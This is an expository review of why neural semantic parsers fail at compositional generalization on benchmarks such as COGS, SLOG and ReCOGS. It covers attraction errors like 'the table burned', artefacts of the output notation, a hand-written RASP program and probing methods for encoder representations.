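# Probing and causal intervention as explanations of compositional generalization failures in semantic parsing

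## Compositional generalization in semantic parsing and where a model can fail

Compositional generalization is the correct handling of new combinations of familiar words and structures. Anyone who understands *John loves Mary* also understands *Mary loves John*. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) gives the example of a person who has just learned an invented verb, *to dax*, and can immediately follow the instruction *dax twice*. Linguists explain this ability by the principle of compositionality: the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how syntax combines them. Richard Montague formalized the principle around 1970, and *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) presents his version as a pair of matching rules. If a syntactic rule F builds the phrase γ = F(α, β),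 then a semantic rule G builds its meaning γ′ = G(α′, β′) from the meanings of α and β. Because G takes no other input, the phrase *the cake on the table* has the same meaning whether it is a subject or an object.

A semantic parser maps a sentence to a logical form, a formal representation of its meaning. Much of a logical form is predicate-argument structure, which specifies which participants go with which verb and in what role. The agent of a verb performs the action, the theme undergoes it, and the recipient receives something. Neural semantic parsers learn the mapping from examples, and they can score almost perfectly on sentences like those in their training data but near zero on new arrangements of the same parts. Because a logical form states every role, an incorrect one shows which participant the parser assigned to the wrong role.

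### The cake and the table

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, a benchmark of synthetic English, illustrate the problem with two short sentences. The training data contain sentences such as *Noah ate the cake on the plate*, paired with this logical form:

```
*cake(x3) ; *plate(x6) ; eat.agent(x1, Noah) AND eat.theme(x1, x3)
    AND cake.nmod.on(x3, x6)
```

Each variable takes its number from a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, so x3 is the cake and x1 is the event of eating. The asterisk marks a noun with *the*. The term `eat.theme(x1, x3)` makes the cake the thing eaten, and `cake.nmod.on(x3, x6)` attaches the plate to the cake as a modifier. The test then asks for the meaning of *The cake on the table burned*:

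```
*cake(x1) ; *table(x4) ; cake.nmod.on(x1, x4) AND burn.theme(x5, x1)
```

The cake is a theme here because burning happens to it. (Some published versions of this example number the burning event x3, which must be a slip, since *burned* is word 5.) A parser can come very close to this answer and still get the meaning wrong:

```
*cake(x1) ; *table(x4) ; cake.nmod.on(x1, x4) AND burn.theme(x5, x4)
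```

In this output, the table is what burns. The words and the modifier are right, and only one index has changed. This is an attraction error, in which the parser assigns the verb's role to a nearby noun inside a modifier instead of to the noun that the modifier describes. The obvious source of such an error is the COGS training set, where prepositional phrases modify only objects. A parser that took the nearest noun to the left of the verb as the subject would do well on all of the training sentences.

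Most of the models in question are sequence-to-sequence models, in which an encoder turns the input into vectors and a decoder writes the output from them, one symbol at a time. In the recurrent networks that Lake and Baroni studied, the encoder compressed a whole command into one vector. A Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, computes a vector for every word at every layer, and its decoder uses the encoder's final vectors and the symbols it has already written. A representation is the vector of activations that a model computes for a word or a sentence at some layer. When the decoder has written `burn.theme(x5,` and must choose between x1 and x4, all the information it has comes from those representations or from its own output so far.

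### COGS and the split between words and structures

Lake and Baroni showed in 2018 that a network's test accuracy can depend heavily on how the test commands are chosen. Their benchmark, SCAN, pairs commands such as *jump twice* with sequences of actions. When they divided the commands at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, their best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. With a random split, the training set contains commands very similar to almost every test command. When they instead held out all commands that require longer action sequences than any in training, the best average accuracy fell to 20.8%.

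COGS applies the same idea to a wider range of English. Kim and Linzen generated the sentences from a grammar and left systematic gaps in the 24,155 training examples. The generalization set fills those gaps with 21 types of test case, 1,000 sentences for each. Eighteen of the types call for lexical generalization: a known word appears in a known structure in which it did not occur in training. The noun *hedgehog*, for instance, occurs in training only as a subject (*A hedgehog ate the cake*) and in the test as an object (*The baby liked the hedgehog*). The other three call for structural generalization, where the arrangement of phrases is itself new, whatever the words:

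- A prepositional phrase modifies a subject, after training in which such phrases modify only objects. The burning cake belongs here.
- Prepositional phrases nest inside one another more than two deep, as in *the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor*.
- Clauses nest more than two deep, as in *Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced*.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes the lexical types as template filling. The logical form for the hedgehog sentence has the same shape as forms in the training set, so the parser only has to put a new noun in an existing slot. The structural types don't fit any stored template.

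In 2020 Kim and Linzen trained a small Transformer and two kinds of LSTM, a type of recurrent network, from scratch. The models scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences but averaged only 16–35% on the generalization set, where the Transformer scored highest. Generalization scores had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points across runs that differed only in their random seed. A Transformer with five times as many parameters did no better. Raising the number of training sentences for each held-out word from one to 100 considerably improved scores on the lexical types, but scores on all three structural types stayed at or near zero.

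Those averages are now out of date, but the underlying divide persisted. In *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, Yao and Koller (2022) compared BART and T5, sequence-to-sequence Transformers pretrained on large amounts of text, with LeAR and the AM-Parser, two structure-aware parsers that have linguistic structure built into their design.

| Accuracy on COGS (%) | Modifier on subject | Nested clauses | Nested modifiers | 18 lexical types | Overall |
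|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0 | 0 | 12 | 91 | 79 |
| T5 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 97 | 83 |
| LeAR | 93 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| AM-Parser | 78 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 |

The last column is a poor guide to the first three because lexical types make up 18/21 of the generalization set. A parser with no structural generalization can therefore reach 86%, and T5 comes within three points of that. Length does not account for the failures either. Deeply nested sentences are longer than the training sentences, and sequence-to-sequence models handle unfamiliar lengths badly, but *The cake on the table burned* has only six words, one fewer than the training sentence about Noah.

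### SLOG, and parsers with rules built in

COGS has only three types of structural generalization, too few to show much about where it succeeds. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) raised the number to 17. Six types test the depth of nesting, including center embedding (*the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased*). Four move a modified noun phrase into a new role. Two test gaps, the places where a displaced phrase belongs. In *the cat that Emma gave a cake to*, for example, the cat is the recipient although it comes first. Five put familiar verbs into new kinds of *wh*-question. *SLOG* is also more forgiving than COGS. Its scoring ignores the order of terms and the numbering of variables in a logical form, and its training data includes 100 added free-standing phrases, such as *the cat on the table*, to hint that modified nouns can occur outside object position.

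Even so, T5 averaged 40.6% and LLaMA, Meta's 2023 language model, 40.1%. On modified subjects, T5 scored 0.8%. Li and colleagues also found the burning-table error: given a sentence like *A cat on the mat froze*, models often made the mat the subject. Their breakdown by construction suggests that the new role itself does not cause the failures. No training sentence modifies a recipient, yet T5 scored 97.5% on sentences like *A fish was given to a cat on the mat*. It scored only 9.7% on sentences like *Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish*, where the mat comes between the verb and the fish. LLaMA's score fell from 98.2% to 36.3% between the same two constructions.

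The AM-Parser scored 70.8% on SLOG, and its design explains the advantage. A neural network predicts a small fragment of meaning for each word and a tree that specifies how the fragments connect. Fixed operations then combine them. The Modify operation attaches *on the table* to the node for *cake*, which remains the root of the combined piece. The Apply operation inserts that root into the open slot of *burn*. The network can still predict a wrong tree, but if the tree is right, the operations ensure that the cake, not the table, is what burns.

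The best result on SLOG by 2026 comes from a parser of the same general kind. Wei (2026), in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, replaced the AM-Parser's operations with a simplified combinatory categorial grammar, in which a phrase's type specifies whether it combines with a phrase to its left or to its right. *On the table* has the type NP\NP, which means that it combines with a noun phrase to its left to form a noun phrase. This type is the same before and after the verb, so the network that assigns types to words doesn't need to learn a new one when the modifier moves to the subject. The system scored 75.9% with BERT, an older pretrained encoder, and 90.7% with DeBERTa, a stronger one.

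*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) describes an earlier system that learned its combination steps from data and scored 67.3%. It was perfect on 11 of the 17 types and failed on every modified subject.

| System | Composition rules | SLOG overall (%) | Modifier on subject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch | none | 27.1 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA | none | 40.1 | 28.9 |
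| T5 | none | 40.6 | 0.8 |
| Wei's earlier system | learned from parses | 67.3 | 0.0 |
| AM-Parser | built in, no direction | 70.8 | 57.6 |
| Directed grammar with BERT | built in, directed | 75.9 | 92.8 |
| Directed grammar with DeBERTa | built in, directed | 90.7 | 94.5 |

The parsers at the bottom of the table relied on hand-designed grammars, which T5 did not have. Wei wrote 37 combination rules by hand and added four types specifically for relative clauses and questions. Even the system with learned steps was trained on parses produced by a hand-designed grammar. The high scores therefore show how well a parser can do when it has to learn only the types of words, but not whether a network could find the rules unaided. Built-in rules can also limit a parser. The AM-Parser fails on all questions like *What did Ava say that the cat saw?*, because they require a tree with crossing branches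 and the version that Li and colleagues tested cannot build one. It also needs enough examples of individual words. Weißenhorn and colleagues measured 98.4% on COGS with 100 training sentences for each held-out word, but 78.3%, with large swings between runs, with only one.

Not every large language model scores as low as T5 and the first LLaMA. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) reported 99.2% on the COGS generalization set for a prompted model that first broke each sentence down into a syntactic tree and then solved the pieces in order. This result is hard to interpret because pretraining text is full of subjects with modifiers, so researchers cannot withhold this structure from the model. Li and colleagues express the same reservation about the pretrained models in their tests. Small models trained on controlled data remain useful for diagnosis because researchers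 know exactly what was missing from the training data.

### Five places where the failure could lie

Kim and Linzen concluded that Transformers and LSTMs find composing structures harder than placing new words, and Yao and Koller extended this conclusion to sequence-to-sequence models in general. Moisio and colleagues consider it premature to blame the architecture until the same result appears on several kinds of task or someone identifies a defect in the model's inner workings. Several kinds of defect could explain the failures, but some possible explanations don't involve a defect.

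The encoder may not represent the structure. If the vectors for *cake*, *table* and *burned* do not encode that *on the table* belongs to the cake, the decoder cannot recover that relation. The best remaining clue would be closeness to the verb, which would suggest that the table burned. Yao and Koller doubted this explanation from the start because earlier studies had found rich grammatical information in pretrained models. A small classifier they trained on BART's encoder output did recover most of the roles.

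Another possibility is that the encoder represents the structure in a form that does not carry over to new positions. For example, the model might mark "this noun has a modifier" in one way for nouns after the verb and in another way for nouns before it. The information would be present in both cases, but a decoder that saw modifiers only on objects in training would not have learned to use the mark on subjects. This possibility bears on an old dispute. In 1988 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn challenged neural networks to show systematicity, the property by which a mind that can think *John loves Mary* can also think *Mary loves John*. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) points out that their challenge concerned representations, whereas most benchmarks test behaviour. A model could pass either kind of test and fail the other.

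The decoder may also fail to use information available to it, because it can rely too heavily on its own previous output to predict what comes next. Given *The baby on a tray in the house screamed*, T5 produced a form in which the baby is the agent of the screaming and the tray is its theme. Yao and Koller suspect that the model reused the pattern of training sentences with a modified object. They also gave BART the correct syntactic tree as part of its input, but its accuracy on modified subjects stayed at 0%, which they attribute to a weakness in the decoder. This is reasonable, but the failure could also lie in the encoder, because a tree with a modifier inside the subject was as new to it as the plain sentence had been.

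The output format may hide a parser's success. COGS numbers its variables by word position, so a modified noun in training never has a number as low as x1. A parser might therefore work out that the cake burned and still fail to write `cake.nmod.on(x1, x4)`. *ReCOGS* (2023) separates this obstacle from the structural problem. Strict scoring can also hide success. Wei notes that on one type of question in SLOG, T5 scores 47.2% when its output must match the reference symbol for symbol and 98.5% when term order and variable names are ignored. Modified subjects show no comparable gain, because T5's 0.8% on them is already the lenient score.

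The last possible source of failure is the training data, which may not determine the rule. Every COGS training sentence fits both a grammar in which any noun phrase can take a prepositional phrase and one in which only objects can. Natural languages do treat subjects and objects differently in many ways, so a learner could settle on the narrower grammar without misinterpreting the training data. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) argue similarly in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* that differences in accuracy across COGS reflect properties of the tasks.

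Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026), in *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, measured the gap without training any model. They gave each word an address, which is the chain of relations that leads to it from the main verb. In the sentence about Noah, the address of *plate* is theme, then *on*. They then counted how many test sentences the training data license, meaning that the overall pattern of addresses has a precedent and every word has occurred at its address before. The training data license 2.5% of the test sentences with modifiers on subjects. This rises to 60.4% if a learner ignores all but the last relation in each address, and to 92.0% if the learner also treats agents, themes and recipients as one category. The data therefore support the right answer only for a learner that ignores distinctions it needs elsewhere to say who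 did what. Maeda and colleagues chose these simplifications themselves, and their analysis does not show which of them a Transformer makes.

Moisio and colleagues reject the conclusion that the test is unfair. People readily understand subjects with a structure they have never encountered. A Transformer's accuracy on modified subjects also rose from about 2% to 92% when the training data included more kinds of noun phrase, even though no subject in that data contained a prepositional phrase.

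### Why accuracy cannot decide between them

Any of the five explanations would predict a score of zero on modified subjects. Exact-match scoring also hides differences that are visible in the output, because it counts a parse in which the table burns and a parse in which the cake burns but the modifier has the wrong number as one error each. Reading the outputs reveals these differences but not why the table burns in the first parse. A decoder can produce the same x4 whether it never received the attachment information, could not extract it, or did not use it.

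High accuracy can be just as ambiguous. Yao and Koller turned COGS into a question-answering task, in which the model reads *The cake on the plate burned* and the question *What was burned?* and has to return *the cake on the plate*. BART, which scored 0% on modified subjects when it had to write logical forms, scored 99% here, and T5 scored 100%. But a model can find the answer by copying everything to the left of the verb, without identifying the head noun, so these scores don't show that the models understood the sentences and that the logical form was the only obstacle. When Yao and Koller wrote questions that no such shortcut could answer, BART scored between 14% and 37%, depending on the construction, and T5 between 16% and 22%.

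The explanations can also be true together. If training data contain modifiers only on objects, an encoder might learn to represent modification differently before and after the verb, and the decoder would then fail on the unfamiliar representation. The data, the encoder and the decoder would all contribute to the failure. More varied training sentences might fix it, and so might a decoder with built-in composition rules. Since either change could raise the score, a higher score would not show where the failure arose.

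## Reading the errors and ruling out artefacts of the output format

Searching inside a parser for a gap in its handling of syntax is a waste of effort if the output format alone causes the failure. Researchers therefore first check how much of the failure depends on the notation of the logical forms, then look for patterns in the remaining errors.

### Symbols that carry no meaning

In *ReCOGS*, Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts measured how much the notation of COGS affects models' scores on the benchmark. They trained small Transformers and LSTMs from scratch on rewritten versions of COGS, with 20 runs for each version. Their simplest change removed the x and the underscore from every variable. COGS writes a variable as three separate symbols, such as `x _ 1`, and the first two carry no information because they are the same for every variable. With this change, `eat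 . theme ( x _ 1 , x _ 3 )` becomes `eat . theme ( 1 , 3 )`.

This raised the Transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% on one lexical type, in which a name that occurs only on its own in training appears as an object in the test. The likely reason is that the decoder tended strongly to write x after a comma, even where the answer requires a name. In the original training data, a comma precedes an x 44,846 times but precedes *Emma*, the most frequent name, only 4,279 times. Some of the apparent failure of lexical generalization came from this imbalance. However, the Transformer's overall accuracy rose only from 81.3% to 83.6%, and its accuracy on the structural types did not improve significantly.

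### Variables numbered by position

The numbering of variables matters more for structural generalization. Because the numbers follow word positions, a deeply nested sentence can require numbers that never occur in training. If the highest number in the training data is 47, the model's vector for 48 still has its random starting values at test time. Wu and colleagues joined existing training sentences end to end and renumbered the variables in their logical forms, which produced examples with high numbers but no deeper nesting. Adding up to 3,072 of these examples to the training data raised accuracy on nested clauses and nested modifiers well above the best published results, which suggests that much of the apparent difficulty with depth was due to length.

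Output length does not explain all of the failure. Li and colleagues divided the deeply nested sentences in SLOG by whether the correct output was longer than any in training. No Transformer parsed any of the longer ones correctly. But even on nested clauses with outputs within the training range, the Transformer trained from scratch scored 3.0%, T5 17.7% and LLaMA 40.2%. The joined examples may have helped more because they gave the models practice with many long outputs, but neither experiment tested this.

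Modified subjects require an unfamiliar order of terms as well as unfamiliar low numbers. The correct form for *The cake on the table burned* has `cake.nmod.on(x1, x4)` as its first term after the list of nouns with *the*, where no modifier term occurs in training. Wu and colleagues examined the outputs for modified subjects and found none with a modifier term in that position.

They then altered some of the training sentences so that modifiers would have low position numbers. One change moved a modified object to the front, as in *The box in the tent Emma was lended*. Another inserted the filler word *um* to shift the positions of other words. A third added participial phrases, as in *A leaf painting the spaceship froze*.

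| Change to the training sentences | LSTM, modified subjects (%) | Transformer, modified subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Modified objects moved to the front | 8.1 | 18.6 |
| Objects moved to the front, plus filler words | 8.7 | 20.5 |
| Participial phrases with a label of their own | 54.9 | 24.7 |
| Participial phrases labelled like prepositional ones | 88.7 | 82.7 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the variable names are mostly responsible for the lack of progress on modified subjects, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. The participial sentences include modified subjects, and in the last row the participial phrases have the same `nmod` label as prepositional phrases. The models with high scores had therefore already been trained on something close to the missing structure. Moving objects to the front and adding filler words tests the numbering better, and the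 Transformer still failed on about four sentences in five. SLOG's free-standing phrases also place modified nouns at x1, yet a Transformer trained from scratch scored zero on SLOG's modified subjects.

### Scoring the meaning instead of the string

COGS originally scored outputs by string matching, which is stricter than the meaning requires because variable names are arbitrary if used consistently, and the order of terms joined by AND does not affect the meaning. Wu and colleagues proposed semantic exact match instead, which counts an output as correct if some one-to-one renaming of its variables makes its set of terms identical to the reference set. For the simple logical language of COGS, this amounts to checking that the two forms have the same meaning.

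The burning cake shows what the measure forgives. This output uses the wrong numbers throughout:

```
*cake(x7) ; *table(x2) ; cake.nmod.on(x7, x2) AND burn.theme(x9, x7)
```

Renaming x7 to x1, x2 to x4 and x9 to x5 produces the reference, so the output is correct. Renaming cannot correct an output in which the table is the theme of *burn*, because the terms for *cake* and *table* determine which variable stands for which object. Attraction errors therefore count as errors under either measure.

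Li and colleagues achieved a similar effect by sorting the terms alphabetically and renumbering the variables in order of appearance. Their scores show how unevenly string matching affects different models and constructions:

| Accuracy on SLOG (%) | String match | Order and numbering ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch, overall | 24.2 | 27.1 |
| T5, overall | 23.4 | 40.6 |
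| LLaMA, overall | 27.6 | 40.1 |
| T5, questions like *Who was helped by Emma?* | 20.3 | 100.0 |
| T5, center embedding three levels deep | 0.0 | 64.1 |
| T5, modified subjects | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| LLaMA, modified subjects | 12.3 | 28.9 |

When scored by string matching, T5 appeared unable to handle center embedding at a depth between those in its training data, but most of its parses had the right meaning. String matching also counted more than half of LLaMA's correct parses of modified subjects as wrong. However, T5 and the Transformer trained from scratch did get the meaning wrong on modified subjects.

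### What remains in ReCOGS

The ReCOGS benchmark combines these lessons. It drops the redundant prefix, adds the joined examples, moves some modified objects to the front and inserts filler words. It also separates events from roles and replaces position numbers with random ones. A form for the burning cake might look like this:

```
*cake(23) ; *table(7) ; nmod.on(23, 7) AND burn(41) AND theme(41, 23)
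```

Each original training sentence appears with five different sets of numbers, and the score is semantic exact match. No test type scores zero any longer, but on modified subjects the LSTM averaged only 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%. Both models did better overall on ReCOGS_pos, a variant that keeps the position numbers, and 20 Transformers of the same design averaged 19.7% on its modified subjects. Position numbers had therefore helped the models as well as hindered them, because a decoder can copy a number from a word's place in the sentence, whereas with random numbers it must track which number it has assigned to each noun.

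Changing the notation can also make a task too easy. One popular version of COGS has no variables and represents *A zebra needs to walk* as `need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))`. Wu and colleagues point out that this form could equally describe a zebra that needs a different zebra to walk. Scores on this version are high partly because models don't have to distinguish the two meanings. The prompted language model that scored 99.2% on COGS used this notation. Li and colleagues note that the ambiguity disappears if no sentence repeats a noun, as in SLOG, but they still recommend the original forms for evaluation.

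### Patterns in the wrong parses

Li and colleagues found several patterns in the errors that remain under lenient scoring. Given *Emma gave a fish to the cat on the mat*, models often put the fish on the mat. A rule that attaches modifiers to the noun right after the verb would explain this mistake, and it fits the training data. A preference for the closest noun would not explain it, because the cat is nearer to the mat than the fish is. For questions about a recipient, such as *Who did Noah give the cake to?*, T5 made the question word the theme in 94.6% of cases, as it is in training questions about objects.

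The burning-table error resembles what the linguist Otto Jespersen called attraction, people's tendency to make a verb agree with the nearest noun instead of the head of the subject, as in *the key to the cabinets are lost*. A parser trained from scratch on COGS can't have learned attraction from human mistakes, because a grammar generated all of its training sentences. The error must come from the way the parser solves the task.

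### A program without trees

One way to find a possible cause is to write a program that solves the task under the constraints of a Transformer and see where it would go wrong. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a language for writing such programs. Its operations correspond roughly to the parts of a Transformer. Some transform the value at each position separately, as feed-forward layers do. Others move information between positions, as attention heads do.

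*Tracr* (2023) gives a small example of the second kind. A select operation compares positions and produces a table of ones and zeros, in which each row shows where one position reads from. An aggregate operation then averages the values it finds there:

```
selection      values            result
[1 0 0]
[0 0 0]        [10, 20, 30]      [10, 0, 15]
[1 1 0]
```

The first position reads only the 10, the second reads nothing and receives 0, and the third averages 10 and 20. Because each operation has a counterpart in the network, a RASP program that performs a task is evidence that a Transformer could perform it too. Weiss and colleagues also trained Transformers on several small tasks and found that RASP programs helped predict how many layers and heads the Transformers needed.

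A hand-written RASP program can parse COGS without building any phrase out of smaller phrases. It works in three steps:

1. It looks up the part of speech of each word and, for verbs, the constructions in which they can occur.
2. In the encoder, it compares the sentence with 19 flat patterns taken from training examples. *Ella sold a customer a car* matches noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, noun phrase, and this pattern makes the three nouns the agent, recipient and theme in that order.
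3. In the decoder, it writes the logical form one symbol at a time and counts what it has already written to decide what comes next. After the roles, it writes one modifier term for each preposition and links the nouns on either side.

Prepositional phrases would disrupt the patterns because they add nouns. The training sentence *Isabella forwarded a box on a tree to Emma* has four nouns, but its verb has only three roles to fill. The program therefore needs one more rule, which skips any noun that follows *in*, *on* or *beside* when assigning roles. This leaves Isabella, the box and Emma. The training data require this rule for modified objects, but it works just as well on modified subjects. In *The cake on the table burned*, it skips the table and leaves the cake.

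The program's scores are far above those of trained Transformers of the design that Wu and colleagues used:

| Accuracy (%) | Modified subjects | Nested modifiers | Nested clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat program on ReCOGS_pos | 92.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Flat program on COGS, string match | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.9 |
| Trained Transformers on ReCOGS_pos | 19.7 | 40.2 | 52.4 |

The programmer attributes the missing 7.8% on modified subjects to a mistake made in haste, which is credible because the COGS version has a perfect score. The program handles nesting easily, although the test sentences go up to 12 levels deep and the training sentences only two. Its rule skips every noun in a chain of prepositional phrases, and its decoder adds a modifier term for each preposition.

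COGS can therefore be solved without tree-shaped representations, at least by a program that knows every word's part of speech in advance. A flat rule is enough because COGS always attaches a prepositional phrase to the noun just before it. In ordinary English, the phrase *on the mat* in *Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the mat* could describe the ball, the bottle or where the seeing happened.

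The program also shows how training on objects can be enough to handle subjects. Its rule ignores whether the noun is an agent, a theme or a recipient, much like the simplifications that Maeda and colleagues applied to the training data. A person supplied this rule too, so a Transformer might not discover it.

### Predicting the mistakes of trained Transformers

Without the skip rule, the program would take the noun nearest the verb as the subject. If trained Transformers use flat patterns but have not learned this rule, their errors should show the same preference. Ten Transformers trained from scratch on ReCOGS_pos provided a test. The count covered sentences with one verb and a modified agent to its left, and only outputs with a single wrong term. Of 767 such errors, 765 were in the agent term. In 740 of those 765, or 96.7%, the model had chosen the noun nearest the verb. For *The baby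 beside a valve painted the cake*, for instance, the valve became the painter:

```
correct:  paint(5) AND agent(5, 1) AND theme(5, 7)
output:   paint(5) AND agent(5, 4) AND theme(5, 7)
```

General confusion would have produced errors in the theme as well, or agents that referred to arbitrary words. The pattern was fairly consistent across the ten models. In seven of them, every agent error was the predicted one, and the lowest share in any model was 76%.

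Sentences with two nested modifiers allow a finer test because they contain two nouns that could be wrongly chosen as the agent. In *A girl on the stool on the table drew a frog*, the predicted error is that the table, rather than the stool, draws the frog. All 22 errors of this kind matched the prediction, whereas a random choice between the two nouns would have matched about half the time. The sample is small, but it is evidence against a simpler rule of always picking the first noun after a preposition.

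The hypothesis also predicts failures outside subject position. Moving the modifier in *Liam gave the monkey a chalk in the container* produces *Liam gave the monkey in the container a chalk*, where the container comes between the verb and the chalk. On 328 sentences altered this way, ten Transformers averaged 13%, although results varied widely between runs. This agrees with the low scores on the same construction in SLOG, where Li and colleagues measured 4.5% for a Transformer trained from scratch.

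Adding these altered sentences to the training data did not significantly improve accuracy on modified subjects, so the models had not learned a skip rule that covers every role. Adding layers did not help either, although building phrases out of smaller phrases could require a layer for each step, and two layers might have been too few. Transformers with three layers scored 16.2% on modified subjects and those with four scored 19.3%, compared with 19.7% for the original two-layer models. These results do not rule out tree-shaped representations in much deeper or pretrained models.

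### From an error to a hypothesis about the inside

The 767 attraction errors counted are only about a tenth of the failures, since ten models with an accuracy of about 20% would get roughly 8,000 of their 10,000 test sentences wrong. The count excludes outputs with several mistakes, which are common. It also excludes the burning cake example, because the cake is a theme.

The network may not be running the program, even when it makes the errors the program predicts, because a simpler rule could produce the same outputs. In the ReCOGS_pos training data, an agent to the left of its verb is usually the word just before it, so its number is one lower than the verb's. A decoder that had learned to subtract one from the verb's number would also choose the valve (word 4) as the agent of *painted* (word 5), and the table in the sentence about the frog. This rule would operate entirely in the decoder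 and require no pattern matching in the encoder. Repeating the count on ReCOGS with random numbers could help separate the two explanations, because subtraction would not work there.

The errors suggest a specific feature to look for inside the model. The Transformers are almost perfect on ordinary test sentences, so they can usually identify the box as the thing forwarded in *Isabella forwarded a box on a tree to Emma*. Their representations may mark *tree* as a noun inside a prepositional phrase. The vector for *table* in *The cake on the table burned* might lack this mark, or encode it in a form the decoder does not use. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's representations, could test for this mark directly. A probe for complete syntactic trees might miss it, because a model could assign every role in COGS correctly without representing a syntactic tree.

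## Probing the encoder for syntax and semantic roles

A probe uses only the encoder's vectors to predict a property of a word or phrase, such as whether *table* belongs to a prepositional phrase. If it succeeds on new sentences, the vectors must contain information related to that property, though the parser may not use it.

Yao and Koller used two probes to find out why BART fails on COGS. One predicts semantic roles and the other predicts phrases, but the procedure is the same:

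1. Freeze the encoder, so that its weights stay fixed while the probe trains. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), which probed BERT in a similar way, gives the reason: an encoder that could still change might rearrange its representations to suit the probing task.
2. Run each sentence through the encoder and keep the vector for every word.
3. Define the labels and work out the correct ones. For roles, Yao and Koller extracted them from the COGS logical forms. For phrases, they parsed each sentence with the grammar that had generated it, which gave exactly one tree per sentence.
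4. Train a small neural network to predict the labels from the vectors. Theirs had a hidden size of 1,024.
5. Score the network on sentences outside its training set.

### Labelling the burning cake

The role probe takes every ordered pair of words and predicts whether the second word is an argument of the first, and in what role. Its input is the two vectors joined end to end. For *burned* and *cake*, this is:

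```
[h_burned ; h_cake]
```

If each vector contains d numbers, the input contains 2d. The correct labels for *The cake on the table burned* form a grid, with the possible predicate on the left and the possible argument at the top:

| | The | cake | on | the | table | burned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| **cake** | – | DefN | – | – | Nmod | – |
| **on** | – | – | – | – | – | – |
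| **the** | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| **table** | – | – | – | – | DefN | – |
| **burned** | – | Theme | – | – | – | – |

`Theme` identifies the cake as the thing that burned. `Nmod` links the cake to the noun in the phrase that modifies it. `DefN`, in the cell where a noun's row and column cross, means that the noun has *the* rather than *a*. A dash stands for the label `None`. An attraction error would put `Theme` under *table* in the bottom row.

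Only four of the 36 pairs have a label other than `None`, so a probe that always predicted `None` would label 89% of the pairs correctly. Yao and Koller avoid this problem by counting a sentence as correct only if every label in it is correct. This measure is strict, since a probe that labeled 99.5% of pairs correctly, with errors scattered at random, would get only about 84% of six-word sentences right.

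The constituent probe classifies spans of neighbouring words. Its input is the difference between the encoder's vectors for the first and last words of the span, such as *on* and *table*. The correct label for *on the table* is prepositional phrase, and the correct label for *The cake on the table* is noun phrase. Spans that are not phrases are labelled `None`. This includes *the table burned*, although it would be a complete sentence on its own. To label it correctly, the probe needs information about the words before it, which can only come from the encoder's vectors.

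### Edge probing

This design is a variant of edge probing, which Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, introduced as a common format for many linguistic tasks. They represent a sentence as a list of tokens T = [t₀, t₁, …, tₙ] and each fact about its structure as a labelled edge:

```
{ s(1), s(2), L }
```

Here s(1) and s(2) are spans and L is a set of labels. In the burning cake sentence, s(1) is *burned*, s(2) is *The cake on the table*, and L contains the theme role. Some tasks, such as labelling phrases, need only one span. The probe pools the vectors inside each span into one vector, joins these vectors and passes them to a two-layer network. It has no access to vectors outside the spans, so it can use information from the rest of the sentence only if the vectors inside the spans already encode it.

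Tenney and colleagues compared each encoder with a baseline that used only context-free word vectors, which stay the same for a given word in every sentence. On the core semantic roles, such as agent and theme, the baseline for the larger BERT model had an F1 score of 76.3, and the full model reached 94.6. (F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds.) The 18-point gain shows that BERT's vectors contain a lot of information about roles beyond what the words alone provide.

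This is less relevant to the sentence about the burning cake for two reasons. First, the probe receives the whole argument as a span, so it never has to choose between *cake* and *table*. Second, nearby words are often enough to identify a role in ordinary text. A baseline with access to two words on either side reached 80–90% of the performance of ELMo, an earlier recurrent model, on core roles. Yao and Koller's word pairs are a better test of attraction because the probe must select the right noun, and in the cake sentence the wrong noun is nearer.

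### The structural probe

Edge probes classify relations one at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the geometry of the vectors encodes an entire parse tree. They used dependency trees, in which each word except the root attaches to another word. In *The cake on the table burned*, *cake* attaches to *burned*, *on* to *cake*, and *table* to *on*. The distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them, so *burned* is one edge from *cake* and three from *table*, even though *table* comes right before *burned* in the sentence.

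The structural probe looks for a linear map B under which squared distances between vectors match these distances in the tree:

```
d_B(h_i, h_j)²  =  (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))  =  ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²
```

If the vectors have m dimensions, B is a matrix with k rows and m columns, and it maps them into a space of k dimensions. B is all that the probe learns. Training adjusts it to minimize the average error over all pairs of words, where d_T is the distance in the correct tree and |s| is the length of sentence s:

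```
min over B:   Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_i,j | d_T(w_i, w_j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |
```

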